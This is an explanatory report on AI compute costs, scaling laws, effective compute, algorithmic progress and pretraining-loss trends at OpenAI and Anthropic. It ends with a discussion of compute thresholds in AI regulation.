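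Ten professional evaluators compared videos from 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. They preferred Open-Sora 2.0 on at least two of three criteria against each of the leading models its team highlighted. This shows that a team can build cheaply on a good open model, but not that the best models are cheap to build.

HPC-AI Tech doesn't seem eager to train larger video models itself. When Guancha asked Yang You in July 2026 whether it would, he said Open-Sora came from a particular phase, when no good model was available, according to the interview on NetEase. He said the company would now build on its strengths in further training of existing models and in performance.

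### Cheaper models and a more expensive frontier

Claims that AI is getting cheaper and claims that it is getting more expensive are often both right, because they refer to different models. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the number of parameters an open model needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months between February 2023 and April 2025.

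A model's parameter count is a better guide to the cost of running it than to the cost of training it. A model with half the parameters takes about half the compute per token to run, but developers often make small models good by training them on far more data, or by having them learn from a larger model that someone first had to pay to train.

Running costs are also forecast to fall. Yan Junjie, the chief executive of the Chinese developer MiniMax, said in July 2025 that the cost of running leading models could fall tenfold within one to two years, as TechNode reported in *MiniMax CEO predicts another 10x drop in AI inference costs* (2025). The consultancy Gartner (2026) is more cautious, expecting the cost of running a model with one trillion parameters to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, or at least 37% a year. Gartner's forecast is for a fixed model size, whereas Yan's is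 for whichever models are leading at the time.

The best models get more expensive to train because developers keep making them bigger. If training data grows in proportion to active parameters, a model with ten times as many takes a hundred times the compute. Wallstreetcn carried a report in August 2026 that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters.

A month later Zhipu told investors that model companies must keep scaling. According to Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *智谱披露算力Scaling模型* (2026), Zhipu estimated that 30 billion yuan would buy about 100,000 P of compute (one P is 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second), 40% of which it would reserve for training and research. If Zhipu was counting 16-bit arithmetic, training the cheaper version of the 10-trillion-parameter model on that share would take about 14 months at 40% utilisation.

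### What Yang You expects of costs

Yang You sees a "lot of room" for faster training and inference. In the July interview on NetEase, he said that better chip manufacturing alone will not deliver these gains and that developers will have to design algorithms, systems and hardware together. For training, he added better scheduling and reuse of memory to the remedies he had given in June. He considers inference the simpler problem, and sees further gains there from activating fewer parameters, choosing experts more flexibly and matching compute to the task.

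He also warned that the high profit margins people quote for AI services often leave out the costs of training, research staff and infrastructure. If so, a falling price per token is a poor guide to what a developer has to spend to stay competitive.

Yang You didn't give a forecast of costs with a number and a date in either the June talk or the July interview. In June he said that communication and memory would be the most urgent problems of the next three years, but not how much solving them would save. Yan Junjie will have been wrong if the cost of running leading models hasn't fallen tenfold by July 2027, but no comparable result could show that Yang You was wrong about costs, because "a lot of room" is compatible with almost any outcome.

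Some of the prices in the cost formula have risen. The Chinese technology site DoNews reported in March 2026 that Baidu's cloud business would charge 5% to 30% more for AI compute from 18 April, citing strong demand and higher costs. Later that month it reported that Intel and AMD planned to raise processor prices by 10% to 15%. The Chinese memory maker CXMT went from a loss to a net profit of 24.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, which fits Yang You's account of a memory shortage.

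These announcements don't show what developers pay to rent a GPU, and prices elsewhere may have moved differently. But price increases of this size can easily cancel out an efficiency gain. If the hourly price rises by 30%, a developer at 40% utilisation has to reach 52% to keep the cost of a run the same.

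## What the view means for forecasting AI capability

Yang You gave no dated forecast of AI capability in the June talk or the July interview, but a forecaster can infer a method from what he said. The forecaster estimates how many chips a leading developer will be able to afford, how fast each chip will be and what utilisation engineers will reach. The forecaster then multiplies these by the length of a training run to get its compute, and uses a scaling law to estimate the expected loss.

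Suppose that in three years a developer has 14 times as many chips, each chip is three times as fast, and utilisation has risen from 30% to 45%. A run of the same length then gets 63 times the compute. The method is attractive because budgets and chip speeds are fairly easy to follow. It has a weakness because researchers fit a scaling law to one set of training methods, and developers keep changing theirs.

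### Effective compute

Forecasters handle this by converting better methods into an equivalent amount of compute. If a new recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOPs to match what last year's recipe did with 6 × 10²⁴, the new recipe is worth six times the compute. This saving is algorithmic progress, and effective compute combines it with the growth of the hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from algorithmic progress

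The table assumes that physical compute grows fourfold a year, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, and that algorithms improve sixfold a year.

| Years from now | Physical compute | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 6 times | 24 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 36 times | 576 times |
| 3 | 64 times | 216 times | 13,824 times |

A forecaster who counts only chips expects compute to rise 64-fold over three years, when effective compute rises about 13,800-fold. If the reducible loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, that forecaster expects the loss to fall by 19%, while one who uses effective compute expects it to fall by 38%.

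Utilisation, Yang You's speciality, is part of physical compute. Raising it from 30% to 45% gives a one-time 1.5-fold increase in physical compute, so without that improvement the three-year rise would be 43-fold instead of 64-fold. Very large batches make the calculation more complicated, because each FLOP achieves less above the critical batch size.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. AI tests go out of date quickly because the best models soon get nearly everything right, so models from different years often have scores on different tests. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model that puts every AI model's capability and every test's difficulty on one scale. They then estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability score.

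The compute data is the weak point, because most developers keep their figures secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models. If outsiders overestimate compute more for recent models than for older ones, algorithms have improved faster than the estimates suggest.

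Controlled experiments give much lower numbers. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public model recipe and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

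*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the rate at about 1.6-fold a year, with data and model size fixed. It bases this on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. At that rate instead of 6-fold a year, effective compute grows 262-fold in three years rather than 13,800-fold.

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. Ho and colleagues compared finished models, so their figure includes better data and training after pretraining. Scale may explain much of the rest, since Patel and Han stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶.

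The NanoGPT analysis also found that savings in FLOPs closely tracked savings in training time, and that other software improvements looked minor by comparison. This seems to be only weak evidence against Yang You's emphasis on systems, because the contestants train on eight GPUs and barely face the communication problem that he expects to limit clusters of thousands of GPUs.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

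Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how pretraining was going inside the leading companies. Then Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and he proposed that developers track log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss.

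OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

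Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's window takes a developer five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

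More compute alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold acceleration. In a scaling law, multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same share of the reducible loss, so the acceleration would require at least seven years of compute growth in one year. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year, it would have to start growing 128-fold a year, and if it had been growing 24-fold, it would have to start growing 4.6 billion-fold. Either pretraining had nearly stalled before 2026, new methods changed the scaling curve, or something is wrong with the measurement.

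There is decent evidence for a stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to the METR analysis, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put unused compute to work. This account is plausible, though gw didn't claim to know it was true. It also fits Yang You's version of the case for compute better than the strong version, because in it the hardware helped OpenAI little until its researchers learned to use it.

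A measurement problem is still possible. Mowshowitz reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, and the published figures may not be adjusted for that.

### From loss to capability

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper, considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out a lot, because loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

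oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his examples, with scores on AECI, an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

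Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in models anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-model frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something pretraining loss does not capture.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but two broad capability indices showed no matching change in trend. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the discrepancy. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes their note as a hypothesis that received less review than METR's usual reports.

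Compute could still be the cause, since reinforcement learning takes compute, and so does letting a model write a longer answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, when developers were expanding both. A forecaster who follows Yang You would have to count these kinds of compute alongside pretraining compute and find a separate scaling law for each, which is close to his advice to keep looking for new directions to scale in.

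### Algorithms that need compute

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, which is a problem for forecasts based on chips. In the same post he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. For example, Dang and colleagues needed a separate training run for each combination of settings to learn how Muon behaves with larger batches.

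Some improvements also help only in large runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale tests and published results together explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the further gain the researchers could explain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute and would have been far smaller without bigger clusters.

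Effective compute multiplies physical compute by the gain from better algorithms, but that gain can depend on the scale at which it is measured. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the new model, so the algorithmic gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the company uses the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOPs, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

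Davidson concludes that the bias is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. But in the invented example, where measurements are yearly, the two estimates compound over three years to 37-fold and 16-fold. Forecasts for a world where chip supplies stop growing should use the lower kind of estimate.

Patel and Han's own figure for model improvements is low, but they argue that much of this work was not meant to save FLOPs. It kept training stable as models and clusters grew, which made more compute usable. Yang You's research on large batches and memory had the same purpose.

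### Can researchers replace compute?

If better algorithms can do the work of more chips, then a company with enough researchers, human or AI, might keep progressing on a fixed cluster. Whether it can depends on how easily research labour substitutes for the compute spent on experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula like the following, where K is research compute, L is labour and both start at 1:

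research output = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A higher ρ means easier substitution between labour and compute. Suppose compute stays at 1 and AI systems multiply labour by 1,000. With ρ at 0.5, output rises 266-fold. With ρ at −1, it only doubles, and adding more researchers barely helps because they end up waiting for experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate whether research labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic estimate found that it can. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which means a realistic experiment takes more compute, they found that each needs the other. Data from four companies over a decade are too limited to choose between the two results, and for most of that time none of the companies had AI systems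 doing research.

Recent data from inside AI companies is suggestive but indirect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, but Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argued that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers at least twice as productive.

Some people attribute the faster progress of Anthropic's models since late 2025 to coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have sped up because it started large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI may have done earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much, and Anthropic's later doubling looks similar. If this explanation is right, the doubling is weak evidence on whether AI labour can replace chips.

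### Zhu Songchun's objection

Kaplan and Davidson disagree with people who forecast from compute alone about how much credit methods deserve, but they all expect current techniques to keep working. Zhu Songchun, the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, does not think that bigger models, more data and more compute are enough to produce general intelligence. In a speech on 19 July 2026, which NetEase republished, Zhu argued that intelligence is subjective and comes from within. In this view, an intelligent agent explores and creates because its own values drive it, whereas current systems passively fit outside data.

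Zhu also argued that the American story of a race to general intelligence serves to draw the world's capital into American data centres. Zhu said the fall in technology shares confirmed earlier doubts about the "big data, big compute, big model" route. Share prices are poor evidence for this, because they can fall when investors have paid too much for a technology that works.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a better test, and they count against the practical side of Zhu's case. A system that only reproduced patterns in its data should not produce groundbreaking proofs, but OpenAI's models began producing them as their pretraining loss fell. Reinforcement learning makes "passive" an even less accurate description, since the model makes attempts and learns from which ones succeed.

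Zhu could reply that people still choose the problems and define success, so the models have no values of their own. That may be right, but the dispute would then be about how to define general intelligence. To forecast what AI will be able to do, we need a task that scaled-up models will keep failing, and the appeal to inner values does not provide one.

### Rules based on training compute

Some laws and proposals single out models for special scrutiny based on training compute. The strong claim that compute determines capability supports this approach. If it is true, regulators can use a threshold in FLOPs to identify the most capable models before anyone has tested them, and can find the developers by looking for large clusters.

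Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 cast doubt on a fixed compute threshold. IT之家 reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish said relying on the higher number had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

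At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the cost formula gives about $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOPs on H200 chips and about $14 million for 10²⁵, which many more organisations can afford. The lower threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs now will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. At the 1.6-fold rate from NanoGPT, the same drop takes almost five years. Anyone who sets a threshold is therefore relying on an uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress.

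International agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters face the same difficulty. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that dangerous models might soon fit on clusters too small to monitor, and noted that Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶. A compute threshold could still catch the leading model but miss models that match it a year later.

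McCandlish suggested that regulators also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Pachocki's proposal to base shared limits on pretraining loss would account for better pretraining methods, which a FLOP count does not capture. But Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for open models also hold for the leading companies.

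Yang You's work on efficiency creates a separate problem for rules that limit the number of chips. A developer who raises utilisation from 30% to 45% can finish a 10²⁶-FLOP run in the same time with a third fewer chips, so a chip limit based on the old utilisation would allow a run 50% larger than its drafters intended. Higher utilisation doesn't affect a threshold set in FLOPs, because a given run still takes the same number of FLOPs.
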